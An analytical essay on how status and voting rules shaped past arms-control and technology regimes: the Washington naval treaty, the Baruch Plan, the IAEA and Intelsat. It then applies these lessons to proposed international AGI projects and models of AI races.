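People remember the treaty for the 5:5:3 ratio of its first three ceilings. Japanese naval planners had wanted 70 per cent of the American figure, or 367,500 tons, which was one and a half large ships more than the treaty allowed Japan.

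The case for a Japanese fleet 70 per cent as strong as the American one rested on a rule of thumb that an attacking fleet needs to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defender. At 70 per cent, Japan would have faced an American fleet 43 per cent stronger than its own, which was below that threshold, but at 60 per cent it faced one 67 per cent stronger.

Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, led the delegation and accepted a naval ratio of 60 per cent. He granted that the argument for 70 per cent "is quite proper if viewed only from the standpoint of naval defense", but he thought security also depended on industry, trade and good relations with Britain and the United States. He doubted that Japan could do better without a treaty. It was struggling to pay for its existing plan of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, and only the United States could lend it money. If the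 talks collapsed, the Americans could keep building, and Japan's ratio might fall below 60 per cent.

He also obtained limits on bases. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan took the lower ratio in return for an American and British pledge not to turn their Pacific islands into naval bases against it. Article XIX of the treaty froze fortifications in the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, though not in Hawaii or Singapore, and Japan accepted the same freeze on its outlying islands. An American fleet would therefore have to cross the Pacific and fight far from any major dockyard. If distance kept one in seven American ships out of the battle, Japan's fleet would be 70 per cent of the size of the one it faced, rather than 60 per cent.

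The treaty also gave Japan standing. Mukherjee (2022), in *Ascending Order*, argues that Japan accepted limits on its fleet to remain among the great powers, as one of a "Big Three" with Britain and the United States. Its naval allowance was nearly twice that of France or Italy. The Japanese delegates reported that the Americans were surprisingly friendly and had taken care not to hurt Japan's honour.

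Vice Admiral Katō Kanji, who was no relation to Katō Tomosaburō, saw the same ratio as an insult. He believed that a sovereign state had a right to equal armament, so he considered even 70 per cent a large concession, and he called the American proposal "outrageous". The freeze on bases could not satisfy him, because it improved Japan's chances in a war but still left Japan publicly ranked below Britain and the United States. His view was in the minority in 1922, and Katō Tomosaburō had the prestige to overrule him and had secured the approval of the navy's senior leaders.

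### The Immigration Act of 1924

Since 1908 the United States and Japan had handled immigration through an informal Gentlemen's Agreement. Japan restricted emigration itself, and in return the United States did not exclude the Japanese by law as it had the Chinese. Few labourers arrived, but Japan saved face because the restriction looked like its own decision.

Congress ended the arrangement with the Immigration Act of 1924, which gave southern and eastern Europeans small quotas but barred immigrants who were ineligible for citizenship. Under a 1922 Supreme Court ruling, that included the Japanese. An ordinary quota would have admitted very few of them, so the ban gave Congress little extra control over numbers. It also publicly grouped Japan with the Asian peoples from whom Japanese leaders had spent decades trying to distinguish their country.

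The US Immigration Act of 1924 set off protests across Japan. Mukherjee holds that it betrayed the sacrifices Japan had made at Washington, persuaded many moderates that the West would never treat Japan as an equal, and strengthened the factions opposed to the naval treaty. Oh (2025), in *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, disagrees, objecting that Mukherjee's evidence comes largely from journalists, scholars and others who did not decide policy. Shidehara Kijūrō, who became foreign minister that year, let the matter drop because he thought further protest would only inflame feeling in both countries. Hardliners also had grievances that predated the Act, since a revised defence policy of February 1923 already cited anti-Japanese agitation in California as a cause of worsening relations with the United States.

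Events over the next few years favour Oh's account. Japan went willingly to another naval conference at Geneva in 1927, which broke down mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed. In 1928 a navy research committee still reported a majority opinion that the Washington system had benefited Japan.

### The London treaty and the exit

Ward (2017), in *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers*, gives the fullest account of how such refusals might lead a country to reject an international order years later. He does not claim that they made Japan expansionist. Replying to critics in Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues (2019), *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table*, he notes that Japan had been building an empire since the 1890s, well before its people concluded that race would always limit their status, a belief he calls "status immobility". On his account, a state that wants more territory or ships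 will usually pursue them within the existing order, but one that thinks the order is unfairly set against it may turn against the order's rules and institutions.

Snubs can affect policy through domestic politics. Each one makes cooperation harder for its defenders to justify, and hardliners can cite it as proof of their own view. Policy may then change because leaders come to share that view, because moderates adopt it to stay in office, or because hardliners replace them.

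The moderates could still win in 1930, when a conference in London extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The diplomat Matsudaira Tsuneo negotiated a compromise that gave Japan about 69 per cent of the American tonnage in these classes combined, but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. According to a Japanese newspaper report in a telegram published by the US State Department, Katō Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, told the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, that this was unacceptable and stressed that Japan had already given up parity by asking for 70 per cent. Hamaguchi accepted the compromise anyway, and his delegation signed the treaty in April. The press mostly approved, and a crowd cheered the returning negotiators at Tokyo Station.

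The quarrel inside the navy over London was far worse than the one in 1922, although Japan had obtained a better overall ratio. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) traces opposition that grew through the 1920s, especially in the General Staff, and ended in a violent clash over London. A rising sense of insult could explain this, but so could a change of leadership. Katō Tomosaburō had died in 1923, and according to a Japan Society review of Asada's work, Asada judged that the navy never again had an effective leader.

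The moderates then lost control. A nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died the next year, in November 1930. Naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in May 1932 and received light sentences amid wide public sympathy. Ōsumi Mineo, the navy minister, forced out the senior officers who had supported the treaties. In October 1934 Matsudaira, who had negotiated the 1930 compromise, demanded a common upper limit for all three navies and said that anything less would look to the Japanese people like a "perpetuation of naval inferiority". That December Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. It walked out of a second London conference in January 1936, and all limits on the size of its fleet ended at the close of that year.

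### Depression, Manchuria and empire

These events follow Ward's route, but they came late. If status denial were enough, Japan should have broken with the naval system soon after 1924. Oh attributes the delay to a consensus among civilian and naval leaders that standing beside the Western powers was worth having fewer ships. They also wanted sound finances, and the armed forces' share of government spending fell from 47.8 per cent in 1920 to 28.4 per cent in 1930. Then the world depression hit Japan just after it had returned to the gold standard. The public blamed the governing elite for its whole programme of austerity and naval restraint. According to Oh, Ward treats the depression and the invasion of Manchuria as largely separate from status.

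Japanese army units invaded north-eastern China in September 1931 without waiting for the cabinet's approval, and the constitution gave civilians little control over them. *The Breakdown in Democracy in 1930s Japan* examines whether the constitution opened the way to autocracy by giving extraordinary powers to the armed services and other parts of the executive. When the League Assembly voted 42 to 1 against Japan's position in February 1933, the Japanese delegation walked out, and Tokyo announced its withdrawal from the League the following month. Ward interprets the withdrawal as a response to a racial glass ceiling. Oh replies that Japanese leaders decided to leave only when the army attacked another Chinese province that February, because they expected sanctions and expulsion to follow. If so, they left partly to save face. Japan still remained in the League's health, labour and opium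 bodies until 1938.

Japan's aims in China are the biggest problem for an explanation based on status. In the round table, Kanti Bajpai objects that security and material ambition could explain much of the behaviour Ward describes, and says Ward admits he cannot tell how much each cause mattered. An equality clause would not have given Japan Manchuria. In May 1934 Saitō Hiroshi, the Japanese ambassador in Washington, suggested that Japan recognise the United States' position in the eastern Pacific and that the United States recognise Japan's in the western Pacific. This went well beyond equal treatment and would have harmed China's interests.

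Status denial therefore seems to explain the hardliners' arguments better than it explains when they won. In November 1934 Matsudaira told an American negotiator that Japanese hostility to the ratio really came from the Immigration Act. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed this as a "smoke screen", and the Act had not stopped Matsudaira from striking a deal in 1930. But the grievance was genuine, and by 1934 few Japanese politicians would have dared to answer it. The navy had helped bring this about. According to *Return to great power competition*, it had been making its case directly to the public since mid-1933.

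## The Baruch Plan and the Soviet veto, 1946

Unlike Japan between the wars, the Soviet Union had formal equality with the other leading powers. The United Nations Charter of 1945 gave the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain, France and China each a permanent seat on the Security Council and a veto. But only the United States had atomic bombs. In June 1946 the American government offered to place atomic energy under an international authority, spread its civil benefits and eventually give up the bombs. The Soviet Union turned down the offer, which required in return that other states renounce atomic weapons, let the authority run the dangerous parts of their atomic industries and accept that no veto could protect a violator.

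### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

By the end of 1945 the wartime allies had agreed that the United Nations should set up an atomic energy commission. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) notes that the Soviet Union wanted the commission to answer to the Security Council on security matters. The other allies agreed, which made the commission's work subject to the veto.

Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare the American position. Five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, did most of the drafting. The best-known of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) published the result as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

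The consultants recognized that reactor fuel and bomb material start with the same ores and the same processes, so an inspector visiting a government's plant would have to judge what the government intended. They therefore proposed that an Atomic Development Authority should own and run all the dangerous activities, and license safe ones, such as research reactors, to national bodies. If only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, the discovery of any other such plant would be a warning in itself. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) see a similar advantage in an international monopoly on advanced AI, which would need less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty. They think it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly, a non-proliferation regime or a regime based on verification is most feasible.

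The American proposal went further than most benefit offers because it would have given up the United States' superior rank as well as offering membership. Oppenheimer and the other consultants accepted, in a passage reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, that after some years of operation the plan would remove nearly all of the country's lead. They believed the American monopoly would end anyway and that the plan would only hasten this. But they also warned that knowledge was part of the monopoly, and that sharing any of it could help a rival build a bomb sooner. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, conclude from this period that radical schemes of control can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence.

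### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised two earlier presidents, to present the plan. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not give up American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own, and he trusted Baruch to defend American interests.

Baruch kept the international authority and added penalties. In his speech to the commission on 14 June, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he listed offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and obstructing its staff. He wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate in the Security Council. He insisted that he was challenging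 the veto only on this subject, and that the United States would lose its own veto there too. He admitted that the solution would require "apparent sacrifice in pride and in position".

Baruch's clause removing the veto over punishments would probably have added little protection. No punishment short of war was likely to work against a violator as strong as the Soviet Union, and the other powers could go to war without the Council's authorisation. But the clause would have established publicly that a majority of states could lawfully punish a great power.

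The timetable also favoured the United States. Control would take effect in stages set out in the authority's charter. One of the authority's earliest tasks would be a complete survey of the world's uranium and thorium, which would have brought foreign surveyors into the Soviet Union. The Americans would disclose more of what they knew after states ratified the treaty, and more once the authority existed. They would stop making bombs and dispose of their stock only when an adequate system of control was working. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes each reduction as following the completion of a stage. If the scheme collapsed halfway, the United States would still have bombs and would know where the Soviet uranium was.

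While the commission was meeting, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which forbade the government to exchange information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. A treaty could override the Act, but Wu suggests that the secrecy rules may have made other governments doubt that the United States would ever share. The United States was also demobilising quickly, and nearly seven million soldiers had left the army by April 1946. OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, points out that Washington had more reason to keep the bomb when it had fewer troops to set against the Soviet army in Europe.

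### Gromyko's counterproposal and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty that reversed the order of steps in the American plan. According to a cable from the Australian delegation, signatories would promise not to use or make atomic weapons and would destroy all stocks within three months. Only the United States had any stocks at the time. The draft set up no international inspectorate to check that the Soviet Union kept its promise.

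In August Gromyko was still arguing that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that the Security Council should deal with violations, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, *Atomic Energy Control*. The Soviet position on inspection then softened. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020), by the historian David Holloway, traces the change through cables from Stalin's papers. In October the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the delegation, warned his superiors that their country appeared to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. These bodies would have worked within the Security Council system, so the concession on inspection left the Soviet veto in place.

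On 30 December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for its report, which included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Some American government histories date the vote to 31 December, when the report went to the Security Council. On the morning of the vote, Gromyko had again asked for an early treaty banning the bomb, according to a press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The majority wanted the ban to be part of a wider control treaty. According to a draft of their findings that Gromyko cabled to Moscow, in the Wilson Center's translation, a ban alone could neither ensure peaceful use nor protect states that obeyed it.

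The Baruch Plan could not take effect without the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have blocked it, but nobody vetoed it. In March 1947 the Council simply asked the UN Atomic Energy Commission for a second report. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Under the plan he would have had to abandon it while the Americans still had their bombs. In the acceptance rule set out earlier, the Soviet Union's best alternative, O, was a bomb of its own within a few years. The material benefit, B, was small by comparison, because nobody had yet built a nuclear power station. Recipients would also have depended on the authority for reactor fuel, which it would have leased to them.

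Control on Baruch's terms would have exposed the Soviet bomb programme and much else that the state kept secret. The international authority's staff would have needed free entry to the country, and they would have managed every plant capable of making bomb material. They would also have decided where to put such plants, which would have given foreigners a say in the Soviet planned economy. Stalin approved inspection bodies in November, which suggests that he did not reject the principle outright, but he never had to admit an inspector.

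Moscow also expected to be outvoted. Gromyko told the Security Council on 5 March 1947 that a majority on the control body might take one-sided decisions and that the Soviet people could not count on its goodwill (United Nations, *Security Council official records, 2nd year*, 1947). The commission's own vote had already shown the Soviet Union in the minority, with only Poland joining it in abstaining. Washington could give up its veto at little risk because it expected to be in the majority. Weighted voting would have been an alternative to the veto, but weights based on atomic industry would have favoured the Americans even more.

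The Soviet veto was also a mark of rank. Only five states had a veto, which made it a stratified right in Ward's sense, and under Baruch's rule states such as Brazil and the Netherlands could have helped to authorise punishing the Soviet Union. But there is little evidence that concern for rank mattered separately. A government that expected to lose every vote would defend its veto even if it cared nothing for prestige, and the cables Holloway describes are mostly about tactics, wording and inspection. Holloway does think Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly, but that was a reason to build a bomb, and a more respectful treaty would not have removed it.

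Holloway doubts that any terms would have succeeded. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely, but he warns that this does not show they thought agreement was possible or even desirable. He thinks it made sense for them to criticise the American plan while presenting a coherent alternative. He quotes Gromyko's judgement, forty years later, that Stalin would not have given up his bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his. Such a late recollection is weak evidence, but the crash programme supports it. The Soviet position had not changed by November 1948, when a draft directive for Soviet delegates, listed with the cables, treated quotas on atomic production as useless without a ban on weapons. If Holloway is right, dropping the veto clause would not have saved the plan, though it would have made the Soviet refusal harder to defend in public.

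### The International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957

In December 1953 President Eisenhower made a much smaller offer. He proposed an agency to which governments would contribute nuclear material for peaceful uses, and he left out international ownership. The Soviet Union first wanted a promise not to use atomic weapons, then dropped the condition and helped negotiate the agency's statute. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into being in July 1957.

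The statute reserved seats on the agency's board of governors for the five members most advanced in atomic technology. The Soviet Union took one, alongside the United States, Britain, France and Canada, and the outgoing board renewed the designation each year. The seat recognised the Soviet Union's rank and gave it a share in governing the agency, but no veto. Each governor had one vote, and most decisions needed only a simple majority.

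The Soviet Union joined the IAEA board even though Western states and their friends could outvote it there, an arrangement it had refused in 1946. But this board had less power over it. The agency was to help members with civil nuclear projects and apply safeguards (accounts and inspections) to check that nobody diverted the material to weapons. Safeguards covered only projects that the agency assisted or that governments chose to submit, so Soviet weapons plants stayed outside. The board could withdraw its help from a violator and report it to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had a veto.

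The comparison suggests that Moscow could accept an agency without a veto when the agency had little power over Soviet security. It cannot show how much the reserved seat mattered, because by 1957 the Soviet Union had atomic and hydrogen bombs and was not giving them up. The agency achieved less than Baruch had wanted, since it did not limit the arms race between the two powers.

### Sharing discoveries to prevent a race

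The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968, gave the IAEA a larger role. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted the agency's safeguards, and in return gained a claim to civil nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a formal model to examine whether a similar bargain could prevent an AI race. Such a race is itself dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which models races without any sharing, finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

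In Stafford and Trager's model, two states start with different amounts of AI knowledge. In each period, each state decides whether to fund research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery by the leader may be transformative AI, which ends the race and brings the winner a lasting benefit and the loser a lasting loss. Neither state knows how many discoveries this will take. Until the race ends, a piece of ordinary knowledge is worth α per period to a state that holds it alone and α/2 to each state if both have it. Sharing one piece therefore lowers the leader's payoff by α/2 per period and raises the laggard's by the same amount.

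Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side breaks the deal, both abandon it for good and act as they would have without it. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

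Both states must prefer this to racing, and that depends on the gap. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the lasting cost of losing is four times the benefit of winning:

| Gap in discoveries | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | would share | prefers to race | race |
| 2 | would share | would stop | deal |
| 3 or more | prefers not to share | would stop | race |

A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to stop racing, while a leader three discoveries ahead is confident enough of victory to keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the deal works only when the gap is between these two. The effect requires high stakes. When they reduce the harm from losing to a quarter of its original level, the deal fails at every gap, because the leader no longer fears defeat enough to share. But when ordinary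 AI knowledge is worth little, a large enough gap always prevents a race, since a distant laggard gives up or takes the deal.

The model also supports offering technology instead of money. A laggard that takes cash and stops its research falls further behind, so its threat to resume the race weakens and the leader eventually has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the money. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish the leader for breaking its promise. In some cases, however, only payments work.

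Stafford and Trager find that deals can survive even if one side cannot observe whether the other is cheating, though in fewer cases. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in Fudenberg and Koh's newer model of two firms, hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace.

The sharing model's payoffs don't include status. Stafford and Trager mention it once, noting that a larger arsenal may bring status even after it has stopped adding to security. Yet their deal keeps the laggard the same distance behind until the leader wins. Suppose we add to their model that this visible inferiority lowers the laggard's payoff by s in every period. In the example above, the leader has a 4 per cent chance per period of ending the race, and both states discount the next period by 5 per cent. The total loss is then s ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.96), or about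 11s. That could make a laggard two discoveries behind prefer to race, and two is the only gap at which a deal is possible in this example.

The non-proliferation treaty offers some evidence of how much such a loss matters. The superpowers' first draft permanently divided the world into states with and without nuclear weapons, and governments without them called it discriminatory. They accepted the division after the superpowers added promises of civil technology and eventual disarmament. Stafford and Trager count nine nuclear-armed states out of roughly forty that could build the bomb, and credit civil assistance with part of this restraint. They also cite the historian Dane Swango, who denies that the United States intended the treaty to trade technology for restraint. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* reports that some critics think sharing civil technology has done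 more harm than good.

Most of the states that accepted this lower rank were years from building a bomb or were protected by an ally's. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no such ally and was three years from its first test, so it was more like the laggard that is too close to the leader to stop.

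## Voting shares in Intelsat and in proposed joint AI projects

The Soviet Union took a seat on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, where every governor had one vote, but in 1964 it declined to join Intelsat, the satellite organisation led by the United States. Intelsat used weighted voting, in which each member's votes are proportional to an agreed share. The shares were set by estimating how much each member would use the system. This let the United States take on eighteen partners and keep control, and some designs for joint AI projects copy the idea. A rival offered such a deal needs to know how many votes it would get and whether those votes could ever change a decision.

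### The interim agreements of 1964

The United States could have built a world satellite network alone. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar find that foreign governments put little pressure on it to share the project. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant mental work.) American leaders chose to share it because they wanted a quick success in the space race, which they were losing, and influence in developing countries, where a network imposed by one power would have won less goodwill. In 1962 Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to build the system with other nations. European governments considered a rival network, realised that they lacked the technology, and bargained as a bloc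 for the best terms they could get.

The interim agreements, opened for signature in August 1964, gave each member a quota that fixed its share of the costs, ownership and votes (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). The United States had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them. The shares were estimated from telephone traffic, including long-distance domestic calls such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American figure.

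The governing committee was supposed to seek unanimity. If it failed, a majority of votes cast was enough for most decisions, so the United States could decide alone. Fourteen listed matters, including budgets, large contracts, launches and the type of satellite, required the American votes plus at least 12.5 more. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so the Americans needed some European support. But if the committee had not agreed within sixty days on certain decisions about the first satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them.

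Members other than the United States had to be nearly united even to delay a decision. They had 39 votes, and the Americans needed 12.5 of them to proceed without delay, so opponents needed more than 26.5. The Europeans together had 30.5, but Britain, France and West Germany had only 20.6. Later members could hold no more than 17 per cent between them, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion to make room, so the American share could never fall below 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6 per cent. COMSAT cast the American votes and also managed the system for the other members.

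In exchange for accepting this, the partners earned a return on their investment, could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts royalty-free, and had a claim to a proportionate share of manufacturing work when their bids were as good as others'. They also had a promise that the terms would change. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and those arrangements had to let every party contribute to general policy. According to Forethought, all sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for better terms later, while the Americans kept control of the early choices they cared about most. In practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

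### The permanent agreements of 1973

Intelsat had 67 members when the renegotiation opened in Washington in February 1969. INTELSAT's *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) records members' complaints. Canada wanted a body "genuinely international in scope and character", managed from within instead of by an American company. Switzerland pointed out that about half the members of the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) had not found it possible to join on the existing terms. Malaysia was more worried about other rich countries than about the United States. It feared that they would set up regional satellite systems, take the profitable traffic and leave poor countries to pay for the global network.

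Abbott Washburn, who negotiated for the United States, recalled in an interview for COMSAT History that the members wanted an international organisation rather than "a U.S. dominated one". He thought the talks took so long partly because it was unclear how far Washington would agree to this. The interim agreement set a target of January 1970 for new rules, but they took effect only in February 1973.

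The new text, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), limited any one governor to 40 per cent of the board's votes and divided any excess equally among the others. The board was meant to have about twenty members. Substantive decisions needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all the governors except three, regardless of their voting shares. The United States, which could block any decision alone before 1973, now needed three other governors to be sure of blocking one. COMSAT also lost management of the system after a transition that lasted until 1979.

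Every state had one vote in a separate Assembly of Parties, which considered general policy and decided on amendments to the agreement. The board ran the satellites and decided on contracts and budgets, so a small state could have formal equality in the Assembly without an equal say in those decisions.

The United States had kept its promise and made substantial concessions. But most of the beneficiaries were allies and non-aligned countries, and Intelsat had achieved global coverage, using the type of satellite the Americans preferred, before serious bargaining began.

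### Why the Soviet Union built Intersputnik

The CIA memorandum *Intersputnik* (1972) lists three Soviet objections to Intelsat, and the main one was the voting rule. If the Soviet Union had accepted its invitation in 1964, it would have received 0.5 per cent of the votes, compared with 0.7 for Sweden and 0.35 for Ireland. A member needed 1.5 per cent for its own seat on Intelsat's committee, so the Soviet Union, which had launched the first satellite, would have had to share a representative with other members.

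Moscow also objected to the aim of a single global system, which it saw as hostile to its own Molniya satellites. It opposed the rule that only ITU members could join, which excluded East Germany, North Vietnam, North Korea and the People's Republic of China.

The small voting share was an insult to the Soviet Union, but the country also had little to gain from joining Intelsat. Most of its long-distance communications were domestic, which is why a formula based on international traffic gave it so few votes. The Americans had not wanted it in the negotiations either. Within a month of the 1962 law, they had decided to keep the talks away from the United Nations, partly because they feared Soviet delegates would stall. The case therefore does not show that the Soviet Union would have joined if offered more votes.

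In 1967 the Soviet Union proposed a rival organisation, Intersputnik, to its allies. It presented the draft to the United Nations in August 1968, with "one nation – one vote" as the main attraction. Soon afterwards it invaded Czechoslovakia, one of the draft's sponsors, which embarrassed the others. By 1972 nine communist states had joined, while Intelsat had 83 members. The 1996 version of the founding agreement, which Intersputnik publishes, gives each member one vote on the board and puts the headquarters in Moscow. The CIA expected the equality to be more apparent than real because, of the members, only the Soviet Union had the satellites and rockets. China has recently proposed an AI organisation of its own.

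Moscow refused to join Intelsat but was willing to use it. In the early 1970s the two superpowers agreed to move their emergency hot line onto both Intelsat and Soviet satellites, and each promised to build a ground station for the other's system. The negotiators drafted the agreement so that the Soviet Union would not have to deal formally with Intelsat, which allowed Moscow to save face.

China joined Intelsat in 1977. According to a United Nations treaty record, the government on Taiwan, which had been a member as the Republic of China, had withdrawn the previous December. The Soviet Union did not join until 1991. *Soviet space cooperation with Intelsat* reports that in the mid-1980s Intelsat officials told the Soviet Union it could invest and earn a return, and would have one vote in the Assembly, but would have no quota of staff posts and no automatic access to technical work. The American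 majority had ended in 1973, so ending it was not enough by itself to get the Soviet Union to join.

### How votes turn into power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. The Banzhaf index, from voting theory, measures how often a member's vote is decisive. In any combination of members that could pass a motion, a member's vote is decisive if the motion would fail without it. A member's power is its share of all the decisive votes, counted across every such combination.

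Suppose the AI leader, A, has 52 votes, and B, C and D have 16 each. Under simple majority, A can pass any motion alone, and the others cannot pass one without A because they have only 48 votes between them. A's vote alone decides every outcome, so B, C and D have no voting power, although each appears to hold 16 per cent of the organisation.

Under a two-thirds rule, A needs at least one partner. Seven combinations can pass a motion: A with one other member (three ways), A with two others (three ways), and all four together. A is decisive in all seven, while B, C and D are each decisive only as A's sole partner. Of the ten marks, A therefore has seven and the others have one each.

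Intelsat's 1973 rules suggest two further steps. The first is to cap A at 40 votes and divide the excess equally among B, C and D, giving them 20 each. A then needs two partners instead of one to pass a motion. The second is to let all members but one pass a motion whatever their votes, which is a small version of Intelsat's second route to a decision.

| Votes of A, B, C and D | A motion passes with | A's power | Power of each other member |
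|---|---|---|---|
| 52, 16, 16, 16 | more than half the votes | 100% | 0% |
| 52, 16, 16, 16 | two-thirds of the votes | 70% | 10% |
| 40, 20, 20, 20 | two-thirds of the votes | 40% | 20% |
| 40, 20, 20, 20 | two-thirds of the votes, or any three members | 25% | 25% |

In the last row, A still has twice as many votes as anyone else but no more power. A leader that cares about appearing to be first could keep the largest published share while conceding a great deal of power in the detailed terms. It could also offer a rival a respectable share that never changes a decision, though the rival would probably notice.

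The index treats every combination as equally likely, which is unrealistic when some members are allies. If B and C always vote with A, D is never decisive, even under the two-thirds rule. The Soviet Union feared being outvoted in a similar way when it defended its veto against the Baruch Plan. A rival that expects to vote alone needs enough votes to block by itself, which under a two-thirds rule means more than a third.

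### Four designs for a joint AI project

In their 2025 paper, MacAskill and Hadshar recommend Intelsat as a model but leave membership and voting shares open. They think a narrow group, perhaps the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), would be easiest to set up. But they recognise that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war. As a compromise, they suggest that a few founders have full access to the technology and offer other countries a lesser membership later.

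MacAskill gives a detailed proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he describes as work in progress. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries and four others chosen for their place in the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Countries that agree not to train frontier models would share 10 per cent, and other states and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, though companies would have no votes. Most questions would be settled by a simple majority. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders.

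On these figures the nine founders together have 67 per cent, barely enough for a major decision. If one of them dissented, the others would probably need votes from outside the group. This gives partners real influence, but only if shares without votes still count in the total. If those shares were excluded, the United States would start with 52 of the founders' 67 points, or 78 per cent, and would meet the two-thirds threshold alone until other countries had bought more than 11 points. The only check would be the requirement for the founders' separate consent, which the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits.

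China could join this project, but MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse to accept it as a founder. China would need the project's permission to train frontier models. Even if it bought all 23 per cent on sale, it could not block a decision that all the founders supported. It would also lack two safeguards that founders have against an American takeover: access to switches that shut down the data centres, and custody of part of the encrypted model weights. MacAskill makes one concession to Beijing's standing, leaving Taiwan out of the founding group despite its importance in chipmaking, to make Chinese participation more likely. The draft treaty invites Taiwan to join under the name "Chinese Taipei".

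Nick Bostrom's open global investment model (2025) relies on share ownership instead of seats for states. One or more AI companies, probably American, would sell shares around the world. Rival governments could buy them, with a limit of perhaps 20 per cent for any one country. The company could issue classes of shares with one, ten or a thousand votes each, and reserve those with more votes for founders and for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and would like both votes and profits to be widely spread.

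The share classes could nonetheless separate money from standing almost completely. Suppose nine-tenths of the shares carry one vote each and one-tenth carry a thousand each. A rival that held 20 per cent of the company, all in the weaker class, would receive a fifth of the profits and about 0.2 per cent of the votes. It would at least invest on published terms, without asking other governments to admit it. But the host government would still regulate the company and could restrict its exports. Bostrom accepts that shareholding is not enough at present to make America's rivals abandon their own projects, though he thinks it might make those projects less urgent.

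Only one of the four designs starts from equality between the two leading powers, with China as a founder and peer of the United States. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib 2025, published by Lawfare) proposes merging a top laboratory from each country, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would concentrate their AI investment in the joint laboratory, so that neither could expect to do better with a secret project. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, and the two countries would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally. Goldstein and Salib give no voting rule, but if each government had half the votes, either could block any decision.

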